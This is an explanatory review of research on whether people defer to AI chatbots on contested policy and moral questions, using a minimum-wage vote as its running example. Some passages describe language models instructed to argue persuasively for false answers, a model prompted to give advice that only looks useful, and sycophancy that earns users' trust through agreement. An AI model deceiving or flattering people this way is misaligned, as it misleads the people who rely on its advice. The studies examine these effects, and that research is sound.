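# Will publics defer to AI systems on contested policy questions?

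## What does it mean to defer to an AI on a policy question?

People defer to an artificial intelligence (AI) when they adopt a view because the AI gave it. Psychologists, philosophers and political scientists have studied this mainly in chatbot use, since many people now ask chatbots about medicine, law, morals and politics. Many political questions are value-laden, meaning that their answers depend on how people weigh competing goals or groups, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer to such a question may be accepting its factual claims, the way it weighs those goals or groups, or both.

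A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model that a company (the model developer) has trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others, and usually adds standing instructions that users never see. Each of these steps can change the chatbot's advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas that reused answers OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had produced in December 2022. Some of those answers recommended sacrificing one life to save five and others advised against it, whereas later versions of ChatGPT took neither side.

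Instructions alone can drastically change the advice a model gives. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o two different instructions. When told to give very useful advice, the model answered a question about idle colleagues with a sensible plan for talking to the manager. When told to give advice that only looked useful, it answered a similar question by recommending daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants.

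### Deference, persuasion and delegation

Suppose Ana has to vote on a ballot measure to raise her state's minimum wage. She asks a chatbot how to vote, and it answers "yes" and gives a paragraph of argument.

Ana might stop reading at the "yes" and adopt it as her own view because she thinks the system draws on far more economics than she will ever read. This is deference, which means adopting a view because a particular source holds it rather than because one has judged the reasons for it. Or she might read the paragraph, compare it with what she knows of wages and shops in her town, and find that it holds up. The same paragraph on an unsigned leaflet would then have convinced her just as well. Both are cases of persuasion, which covers any change of opinion that a message or conversation causes, whether through its reasons or its source.

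Delegating a decision to an AI system is different from deferring to it. If Ana's state let an AI system set the minimum wage, the system's figure would take effect whatever she thought of it. If she only defers to a chatbot on how to vote, she can change her mind before she votes. She could favour letting the system set the wage and still dislike its figure, or she could defer to a chatbot on every ballot measure and be horrified at the idea of giving up her vote.

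Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that a machine can be an authority without having beliefs. On his account, an authority is a source in a much better position than you to get at the truth in some field. Ana's case counts as deference because of how she treats the chatbot's output.

Philosophers disagree about how complete deference should be. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes a "strong view" that laypeople should set aside their own judgement entirely wherever they can identify experts, and Lange considers the same position for AI. The case for it rests on track records. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, you answer them correctly 60% of the time, and your errors are independent. Over 100 questions, you can expect 36 where only the adviser is right and 6 where only you are right. If you can't tell which 6 those are, mixing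 in your own opinion makes you less accurate.

The standard reply, which Worsnip credits to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, is that experts sometimes say plainly absurd things, and a person who has stopped using their own judgement cannot notice. Lange therefore wants users to treat an AI's output as one reason among others. They would follow it by default, but not when, for instance, the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, or they have evidence that the system probably missed.

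Deference is partial when the source's say-so is one reason among several. Landes and colleagues use this looser notion, which probably fits ordinary life better than the strong view does. Ana may find the chatbot's argument fairly good and also be swayed because a chatbot made it.

### Facts, forecasts and weights

The track-record argument cannot apply to all of Ana's question. Her ballot measure involves facts, such as how many people earn less than the proposed wage, and forecasts, such as how many jobs the increase would destroy. It also involves a choice about how much the losers' losses should count against the winners' gains, and an AI cannot have a track record on that choice.

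To illustrate the division, suppose the rise would give one million workers an extra $1,000 a year each, and 20,000 workers would lose jobs paying $25,000 a year. The gains total $1 billion a year and the losses $0.5 billion. If a dollar lost counts the same as a dollar gained, the gains clearly outweigh the losses.

But there are good reasons to give lost dollars more weight than gained ones, since the winners each get a modest raise while the losers each lose a whole income. Let *w* be the number of gained dollars it takes to make up for one lost dollar. The measure is worth passing if 1 billion is greater than *w* × 0.5 billion, which means *w* must be below 2. If *w* is above 2, the measure is not worth passing, even though the facts and forecasts are the same.

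A better forecast would help Ana but wouldn't settle the question. If 40,000 jobs were at risk, the losses would equal the gains and the break-even weight would fall to 1. If 10,000 jobs were at risk, it would rise to 4. The forecast determines the break-even weight, but no forecast can supply Ana's own *w*.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides economic estimates to the US Congress, examined several possible increases in the federal minimum wage. CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* concluded that most low-wage workers would earn more, but others would become jobless and some of those would fall into poverty. For a later plan to raise the minimum to $15 an hour by 2025, CBO forecast 1.4 million fewer jobs and 900,000 fewer people in poverty (Fortune, 2021). Two legislators could accept both forecasts and still disagree about whether to vote for the plan.

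Worsnip argues that an economist may know which policies maximise national output but has no special authority on whether to maximise output rather than equality of incomes. Philosophers use "pure" moral deference to mean relying on someone else's answer to the questions that remain once all the descriptive facts are settled, and they dispute whether anyone should do it. Deferring on a job forecast is much less controversial.

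Ana could in principle split her question the same way, taking the forecast from the chatbot and choosing the weight herself. A one-word answer makes that hard. A "yes" based on adding up the dollars already uses a *w* of 1, but Ana can't tell that from the answer.

She also can't learn from experience whether the weight was a good one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions of science, logic and probability with an AI assistant that argued either for correct answers or for wrong ones. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the one that was always right. There is no correct value of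 *w* to reveal, so people never get this feedback on the value-laden part of a policy question.

### How far advice moves people

The usual way to measure the pull of advice is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) gives a first answer to a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. The result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has moved:

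weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that 40% of a city's restaurant workers earn less than a proposed minimum wage. An adviser says 70%, and the person settles on 52%. They have moved 12 of a possible 30 points, so the weight of advice is 12/30, or 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it outright gives 1.

That 0.4 is close to typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39, though Bailey, Leon and colleagues could not rule out that selective publication had inflated it. Recent figures for AI advisers look similar. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert in a forecasting experiment.

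In most of these experiments the advice is a bare number, so participants have no argument to judge. Moving toward that number is partial deference, and it is sensible because averaging two independent estimates usually cancels some of the error in each. The benefit of averaging is less clear when the question is how much weight to give competing values, because there may be no true answer. That does not seem to make people more reluctant to move toward advice. When the description of the adviser gave no hint of quality, Bailey and colleagues found that participants moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. However, the second category mixes stock forecasts with ratings of services, so it is only a loose guide to politics.

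An average of 0.3 on this measure might come from people who all move three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from people who ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it fully the other 30%, as Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Politically, these are very different publics. Researchers also usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which hides any backlash. And when the advice comes with arguments, as a chatbot's nearly always does, the measure can't separate the influence of the source from the influence of the arguments.

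### Two tests for deference

To separate them, experimenters change one thing and hold the other constant. In the source test, everyone reads the same advice, but some are told it comes from an AI and others that it comes from a human expert. If the name changes how much the advice influences people, they are using it as a source cue, meaning information about who holds a view that serves as a reason to adopt it. Such cues had an effect in Bailey and colleagues' review, where participants moved 32% of the way toward advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality and 48% toward those whose descriptions suggested high quality. In politics, the most familiar source cue is an endorsement from a party or leader.

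The reasons test keeps the source fixed and varies the argument. Some people get a bare recommendation and others get the same recommendation with reasons. If both versions influence people equally, the reasons apparently had no effect, and the influence looks like deference.

Either test can mislead. If an AI and a human expert influence participants equally, the participants may have ignored the source and weighed the advice, or they may have deferred to both advisers to the same degree. Comparing two trusted sources cannot distinguish these explanations without a third group that reads the advice with no source named. Landes and colleagues also raise the possibility that readers may defer to advice because it sounds competent, without considering who wrote it.

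The reasons test can fail in two ways. A bare "vote yes" might set Ana thinking about her cousin's job in a supermarket, in which case she has supplied the reasons herself. Or a paragraph full of statistics might impress her without her weighing any of it, so the reasons add influence while she is still deferring. Political scientists meet the same problem with party cues. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. But people may not have weighed that information as reasons, since a summary by the NOMIS Foundation notes that some voters may read policy details mainly for signals about which position suits their own group.

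Krügel and colleagues, who applied both tests in a single experiment on a moral dilemma, suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that gets them out of it, whoever gives it and however badly it is argued. Neither test isolates this further explanation. Findings also conflict on whether giving reasons makes moral advice more influential. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues found bare recommendations as effective as reasoned ones, whereas in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) the AI's bare answers had little influence and its reasoned ones had a good deal.

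Partial deference is another problem, because a yes-or-no reading of either test will misdescribe it. Suppose a bare "vote yes" from an AI raises average support for Ana's measure by 4 percentage points over a control group, the argument with no source named raises it by 6, and the two together raise it by 10. Someone could conclude from the source test that people defer, and someone else could conclude from the reasons test that people think for themselves, though each test measured only part of the 10-point increase. Only an experiment that includes all the combinations can show how the two effects combine.

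Something like this happens with political leaders. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues with American partisans, some of whom were told that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leader's position moved opinion, often by more than the message did, but the messages remained just as persuasive. People seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information.

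People's own accounts of what changed their minds may not show whether they deferred to an AI. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, participants who changed their minds overwhelmingly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. But the size of the effect depended to some extent on how much participants trusted AI. Landes and colleagues give a stronger reason for caution, because their participants reported more rethinking after advice with good reasons than after advice with none, even though their answers moved no further.

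## Do people trust algorithmic judgement more or less than human judgement?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traces the comparison of human judgement with statistical formulas back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies on matters such as academic performance and parole violations. Meehl concluded that the formulas outperformed people. A later review of 136 studies found that they did so by about 10% on average.

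The experts reacted with hostility when the formulas outperformed them. According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), researchers repeated stories of this hostility until it became widely accepted that people distrust algorithms, and decades passed before anyone tested the idea. When psychologists did test it, their results seemed to contradict each other.

### Abandoning a model that makes mistakes

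Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring human judgement to algorithmic judgement of equal or better quality. They suspected that people forgive a human mistake more readily than the same mistake by a machine. For example, they suggest that a driver who leaves the usual route and arrives 20 minutes late will probably think little of it, but may stop relying on a satnav that makes the same mistake.

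In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read real former students' application details and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off each one was. Another saw the model's forecasts and its errors, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count towards a bonus for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

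Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The result was the same when the task was ranking American states by airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of the participant's own. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform, and 610 of them saw the model do better. But the people who had seen both were among the least likely to bet on the model.

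Watching an admissions model make forecasts lowered people's confidence in it more than seeing their own errors lowered their confidence in themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had not done the practice round and 2.49 among people who had watched the model. People's confidence in their own forecasts fell only from 2.70 to 2.47 after they saw their own errors, a drop small enough to be due to chance. People who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly bet on the human.

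But the participants with no experience of the model trusted it more than they trusted human forecasters, and they lost that trust when they saw its errors.

Control also seems to matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three more forecasting studies and concluded that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Voters who ask a chatbot about a ballot measure always have that control, because they still fill in the ballot themselves.

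### Giving more weight to an algorithm's advice

In the first of their judge-advisor experiments, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some read that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were accurate, because taking an average is a very simple algorithm.

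People moved their estimates 45% of the way toward advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm is called algorithm appreciation. It also appeared in matters of taste. When 215 people forecast how high pop songs would rank in the charts, they moved 37% of the way toward advice attributed to an algorithm and 21% toward advice attributed to people. When 286 people predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date, the figures were 38% and 26%.

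Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, many of them from a society that studies judgement and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers wrongly expected participants to give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from people.

People might give an algorithm's advice extra weight partly because they expect it to be better, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a repeat of the photograph experiment, the human adviser was a single fellow participant, and people could reasonably expect an algorithm to beat one stranger's guess. In the song experiment, though, the human advice came from 275 people, and the gap was just as wide.

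Algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and when the participants were professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

### Why both findings can be true

The most important difference between the two sets of experiments is that Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it make errors, while Logg's participants never learned how accurate their adviser was. Participants in both sets tended to favor the algorithm when they had not seen it make errors.

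The experiments also measure different things, so the same person can look appreciative of algorithms on one measure and averse to them on another. Suppose Ana guesses that 40% of restaurant workers earn less than the proposed minimum wage in the earlier example, and then receives advice of 70%. If she behaves like the average participant in the photograph experiment, she will settle on 53.5% when the advice comes from an algorithm and 49% when it comes from people, which counts as appreciation. But 53.5% is still closer to her own guess than to the algorithm's. If she had to bet on one or the other, as Dietvorst's participants did, she would probably choose her own, which would count as aversion.

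Asking people which they prefer gives a third kind of evidence. In *In Praise of Computation*, people choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings split about equally. Many moved toward the algorithm after learning something about it, while many others did not change their choice. Survey preferences don't show how people use advice once they have it.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argued in 2019 that trust depends on the task, with people relying on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. Logg's song and dating results don't fit this claim well, although participants in both tasks were trying to predict a right answer. Choosing a song for yourself is different, and Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's.

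Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* cites another suggestion, from Castelo and colleagues, that people welcome algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. This fits the dating task well but has little to do with guessing a weight from a photograph. A vote would be hard to classify this way, because Ana is deciding both for herself and for everyone else in her state.

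### Averages over hundreds of experiments

By 2025 there were enough experiments for several teams to pool them. Pooling requires a common scale, because one experiment records bets and another records ratings from 1 to 7. The usual scale is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ from each other:

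d = (average for AI − average for human) / standard deviation

In the photograph experiment, the averages were 0.45 and 0.30 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so d = 0.15/0.36, or 0.42. A positive d means that people favoured the algorithm over the human.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, convert d into a probability. With a d of 0.42, a randomly chosen person advised by the algorithm in the photograph experiment would give the advice more weight than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

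*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. In it, Xin Qin and colleagues propose that people favour AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Where both conditions held, d was 0.27, which means a randomly chosen response to AI had about a 58% chance of being more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human. Everywhere else d was −0.50, and that chance was about 36%. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), co-author Jackson Lu says that people want a doctor or recruiter who sees them as distinct individuals, and think AI works by rote. People therefore tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy or job interviews.

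Results vary a lot around the averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the tasks into four groups at the midpoint of each rating. The last column shows the range in which the results of about four in five new studies should fall.

| Perceived capability of AI | Perceived need for personal treatment | Average d | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
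| Higher | Higher | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Lower | Lower | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

Every range includes zero, so the two conditions predict the average of many tasks much better than they predict a single new one. They still did better than the alternatives Qin and colleagues tried. How much logical reasoning and how much emotion the same tasks involved did not predict where people would favour AI, which is some evidence against the simple view that people trust machines with logic and humans with feelings.

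Two other syntheses found mild aversion overall. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, covers two decades of experiments on consumers, with 440 effect sizes and 76,142 participants. The average d was −0.21, which means a randomly chosen response to AI had about a 44% chance of being more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human. Aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years, and effects were also smaller in more realistic studies. Li and colleagues analysed 287 effect sizes and report an average of −0.15, with a shift of about 0.02 a year in favour of AI, a rate that would more than cancel the average aversion in ten years.

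These syntheses probably share many of their underlying experiments, so they are weaker evidence than three independent syntheses would be. They also disagree on some details. Qin and colleagues found people more favourable to physical robots than to software, while the consumer synthesis found the most negative reactions to robots. The decline in aversion is better supported, since both the consumer synthesis and Li and colleagues found it. Because of that decline, the older averages are a poor guide to how people treat today's chatbots, which many use every day.

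Li and colleagues also compared AI systems that advise with AI systems that act. Acceptance was lower by about a third of a standard deviation when the AI carried out a task with little or no human involvement. This distinction is close to the one between deferring to an AI and delegating to it, so the result suggests that people who would take an AI's advice might still refuse to let it make the decision. Acceptance was also lower for tasks involving moral judgement.

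None of these figures measures how much people defer to AI, because Cohen's d compares their response to AI with their response to a human. A group that moves 35% of the way toward an AI's advice and 42% toward a person's would count as averse to AI, even though the AI influenced it a good deal.

### Applying the two conditions to a minimum-wage vote

The job forecast is the part of Ana's question that best fits the conditions for appreciation. She may well think that an AI can process more wage data than any economist, and a forecast for the whole state is not about her personally. On Qin and colleagues' account, she should prefer the AI's forecast to a human expert's.

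Their account's prediction is much less clear for *w*, the weight Ana gives to lost dollars. The capability condition holds if Ana thinks an AI is better than a person at choosing *w*. She might think so if she sees politicians as self-interested and the AI as neutral. But she might also think that nobody is better than anyone else at choosing it, in which case the condition fails and the account predicts aversion.

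The personal-treatment condition is also ambiguous. A minimum wage applies to everybody, so in one sense the question doesn't require personal treatment. But Ana is asking how she should vote, and if she wants advice that fits her values, personal treatment is necessary. In that case, the account predicts that she will prefer a human adviser.

This prediction might not hold for a chatbot, which can ask Ana what she thinks the state owes people who lose their jobs and use her reply in its answer. The objection that AI treats everyone alike would then be weaker, and she might accept advice from a chatbot that she would reject from a formula.

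Most voters don't have an economist to call, so a voter's only alternative to a chatbot may be a campaign leaflet or no advice at all. In that case, a mild preference for human experts will not stop her from following the chatbot.

### Learning when an AI is wrong

Dietvorst's participants lost trust in the model because they saw its errors, but people talking to a chatbot often can't tell when it has made one. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test how much this matters when the adviser can give arguments for its advice.

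Participants answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the experiments with an AI adviser, the researchers instructed a language model to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

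The table shows the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in that final conversation. Feedback means participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, on a question the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, on a question the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
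| 3: AI, against a confident and correct answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, against a confident and correct answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI, against a confident answer | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human, against a confident answer | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is small enough to be due to chance. With feedback, people adjusted, but not enough. In the first experiment, 61% of people still took the AI's answer on the fifth question, just after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

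Trust mostly started high and then fell. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the AI had a track record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Dietvorst's participants likewise began with more confidence in the model than in people.

Some participants noticed the errors and followed the advice anyway. In the first experiment, participants gave the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and most then adopted its answer. In the second, participants rated the always-right assistant as making fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, yet the two were equally persuasive at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to reject a particular claim but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

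The third experiment also included hints, in which an AI assistant stated an answer without arguing for it. Hints persuaded 17% of participants, and conversations persuaded 42%. On these questions, at least, most of the AI's influence came from what it said in conversation. When participants had feedback, a good record made both hints and conversations more effective, so people were treating the source's reliability as a reason to follow it even when it offered no argument.

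The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues shows that GPT-5 argues about physics puzzles better than a random member of the public does. They summarise it as showing that people trust AI advisers more than human ones, which is a stronger conclusion than the design allows. Participants did not know which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. Those talking to a human were about as likely to guess wrong as right, and the adviser was about equally persuasive whichever they believed. The AI also wrote messages roughly four times as long and used far more mathematics. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would choose between an AI and a human expert.

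An AI adviser that had been right only half the time was 35 percentage points less persuasive than one with a perfect record, while the gap for human advisers was only 6 points. This resembles Dietvorst's finding that people punish a machine's errors more heavily than a person's. But even the less accurate AI was about as persuasive, at 55%, as the human who had always been right.

### Political questions without feedback

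Feedback on political advice is usually late and hard to interpret. If Ana's state raises the minimum wage and employment falls the next year, she can't easily tell whether the wage increase or a recession caused it. A good study might separate the two effects a few years later, but she would have to hear about it and remember what the chatbot had predicted. For most voters, political advice is therefore closer to the second experiment than to the first, and a chatbot that gives bad forecasts could keep its influence for a long time.

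People's existing knowledge gives them some protection against AI arguments for falsehoods. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when participants were 90% confident in their answer, the AI's success rate was about 17 points higher when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as knowing more about a subject were not. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

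All of these findings concern questions with correct answers, and Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results extend to politics and ethics, where people's views can be part of their identity. In all four experiments, participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to give it up, so strong prior views should make people harder to persuade. When participants had feedback, an AI with a perfect record shifted their confidence by 48 to 82 percentage points in the final conversation, depending on the experiment. Typical experiments on AI persuasion, many of them on political and social issues, find shifts of 5 to 15 points.

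It is also hard to tell whether someone has trusted an AI too much on the value-laden part of the question. A person has clearly done so when an AI talks them out of a correct answer about a canoe. But if it talks Ana down from a *w* of 3 to 1, an experimenter can measure how far she moved but can't say whether she trusted the AI too much.

Ana has no correct answers to check the chatbot against, so she may judge it by how often it agrees with her. Jones and colleagues discuss earlier research in which people without feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Judging advisers by agreement works reasonably well on factual questions when people's own answers are mostly right. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed that cue by having the adviser agree with participants exactly half the time. In politics the cue is always available, and it favours sycophancy, a model's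 tendency to agree with the views its user already holds. A chatbot that agreed with Ana on ten familiar issues could earn considerable trust without being right about anything, and she might then follow its advice on an obscure ballot measure about which she had no opinion.

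## Do people follow AI advice on moral questions?

Moral dilemmas resemble the part of Ana's vote that depends on values, because nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. When psychologists ask people whose advice they trust on such dilemmas, they usually say they trust a human adviser more than an AI. Yet in several experiments, an AI's advice changed people's answers about as much as a human's did.

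### Distrust of AI moral advisers

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) is an early account of this distrust. It found that people disliked machines making decisions in life-and-death dilemmas, according to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. But someone who objects to a machine making such decisions could still take its advice.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of moral advice with 2,604 participants. In one of them, 1,008 people in the UK considered dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. After giving their own answer, they read a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI. Some of the advice was utilitarian, recommending the killing because it would have the best consequences overall. The rest opposed it on the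 grounds that killing is wrong even when the consequences are good.

Participants trusted the AI less than a human who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on it for other issues, and they put more blame on anyone who followed its advice. They distrusted both human and AI advisers who recommended killing one person as a means of saving others, for instance smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding with it. Whether participants agreed with the advice explained much of this distrust, but those who agreed equally with advice for and against such killings still had less trust in the adviser who recommended them.

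Participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect to agree again on a different problem, but those who agreed with an AI expected this less. Myers and Everett suggest that people see good advice from an AI as more of a fluke than good advice from a person. If so, Ana may be slower to trust a chatbot that agrees with her on familiar issues than a friend who does.

Distrust of this kind does not stop people from following the advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisers more than AI but still moved their judgements toward what an AI recommended, especially when it appealed to moral rules. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants who went along with the AI gave reasons of their own, such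 as that fewer people would die. These may have been their actual reasons, but people can also think of such reasons after deciding.

### Killing one person to save five

The experiment by Krügel and colleagues in May 2023 used a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. American participants first read advice for or against pushing him. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table shows how many participants then thought pushing the stranger was right.

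| Adviser | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a very large effect in every row. Krügel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in its effect based on who the adviser was or whether the advice included an argument.

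The same advice would probably have smaller effects in ordinary life. Participants read the advice before answering, so they had no stated position to abandon. The analysis also covers only the 1,269 people who correctly recalled both the advice and the adviser, which leaves out the people who paid least attention.

### Advice as an escape

Krügel and colleagues think that people follow such advice to escape a painful choice, and justify their answer to themselves afterwards. As evidence, they report that among people who followed reasoned advice, those advised by ChatGPT rated their source lower on moral authority than those advised by the moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6), but rated the identical advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79).

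A simpler explanation for those ratings is that people who see no moral authority in ChatGPT may follow its advice only when it already seems plausible. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice would then include more people who found it plausible from the start and had no need to justify it afterwards. Among everyone who read the reasoned advice, including those who rejected it, the difference in plausibility was much smaller (3.95 against 3.76).

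If people follow advice for the relief it brings, those who find a dilemma hardest should be the most likely to follow it. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested something close to this with 130 younger and older adults in Japan. Participants judged the bridge dilemma and a milder version in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley toward one person. They then read ChatGPT's arguments for the opposite answer. After reading them, 37% changed their answer on the bridge dilemma and 32% on the switch dilemma. In both cases, people who had found the judgement difficult were more likely to change their answer, but general trust in AI did not predict changes.

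This fits the idea of an escape, but it also fits uncertainty, since a person who is almost evenly torn needs only a small push. Relief is also an awkward explanation for people who had already answered, because the AI's arguments reopened a question they had settled. Some of them might have changed their answers just because they were asked twice, and Tamura and colleagues had no comparison group to show how many.

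Their results do help with a gap in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, which had no group that answered without advice. Before reading any arguments, 27% of the Japanese participants approved of pushing the stranger. If a similar share of the American participants would have approved without advice, the advice against pushing changed few minds, and the advice in favour persuaded more than 40% of those who received it to approve of an act that most people reject.

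### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

People who only want to escape distress should have little use for advice on dilemmas that cause little distress. Landes and colleagues studied such dilemmas with UK participants. In one, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

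The smallest of the three studies had 189 participants, who read advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read altruistic advice, and the supposed author made no detectable difference to their answers. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (58 versus 51 out of 100).

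Another study, with 490 participants, tested whether an AI's record affects how much people follow its advice. People answered a dilemma, asked an AI called AdviceAI about other problems, and then answered the original dilemma again after reading AdviceAI's recommendation. Half of them had received sensible answers to their other questions, and the rest had received nonsense. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first group rated the quality of the advice at 38 and the second at −33. But the final recommendation, which was sensible for everyone, influenced both groups about equally. Selfish and altruistic recommendations pushed people's answers apart by 24 points in the first group and 29 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

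In the largest study, with 663 participants, AdviceAI gave sensible answers at first and then recommended the selfish option, which was to charge $100 more for a laptop. Some participants read good reasons for this, such as that the extra money could pay for education. Others read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length the same. The rest read absurd reasons: that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

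The bare recommendation moved answers 7 points toward the selfish option. The good reasons moved them roughly 10 points, which was not reliably more than the bare recommendation did. The absurd reasons moved them 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it. They suggest the absurd reasons were a warning that the AI was unreliable on this question. Readers may also have wondered whether there was any sensible case for letting the uncle down.

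Landes and colleagues found that good reasons added nothing, but their study could have missed a modest effect. They chose their sample size to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations in people's final answers, which is about 9 points on this scale and more than the whole effect of the bare recommendation. Comparing each person's answers before and after the advice makes the test more sensitive, but may not make it sensitive enough to detect a modest contribution from reasons.

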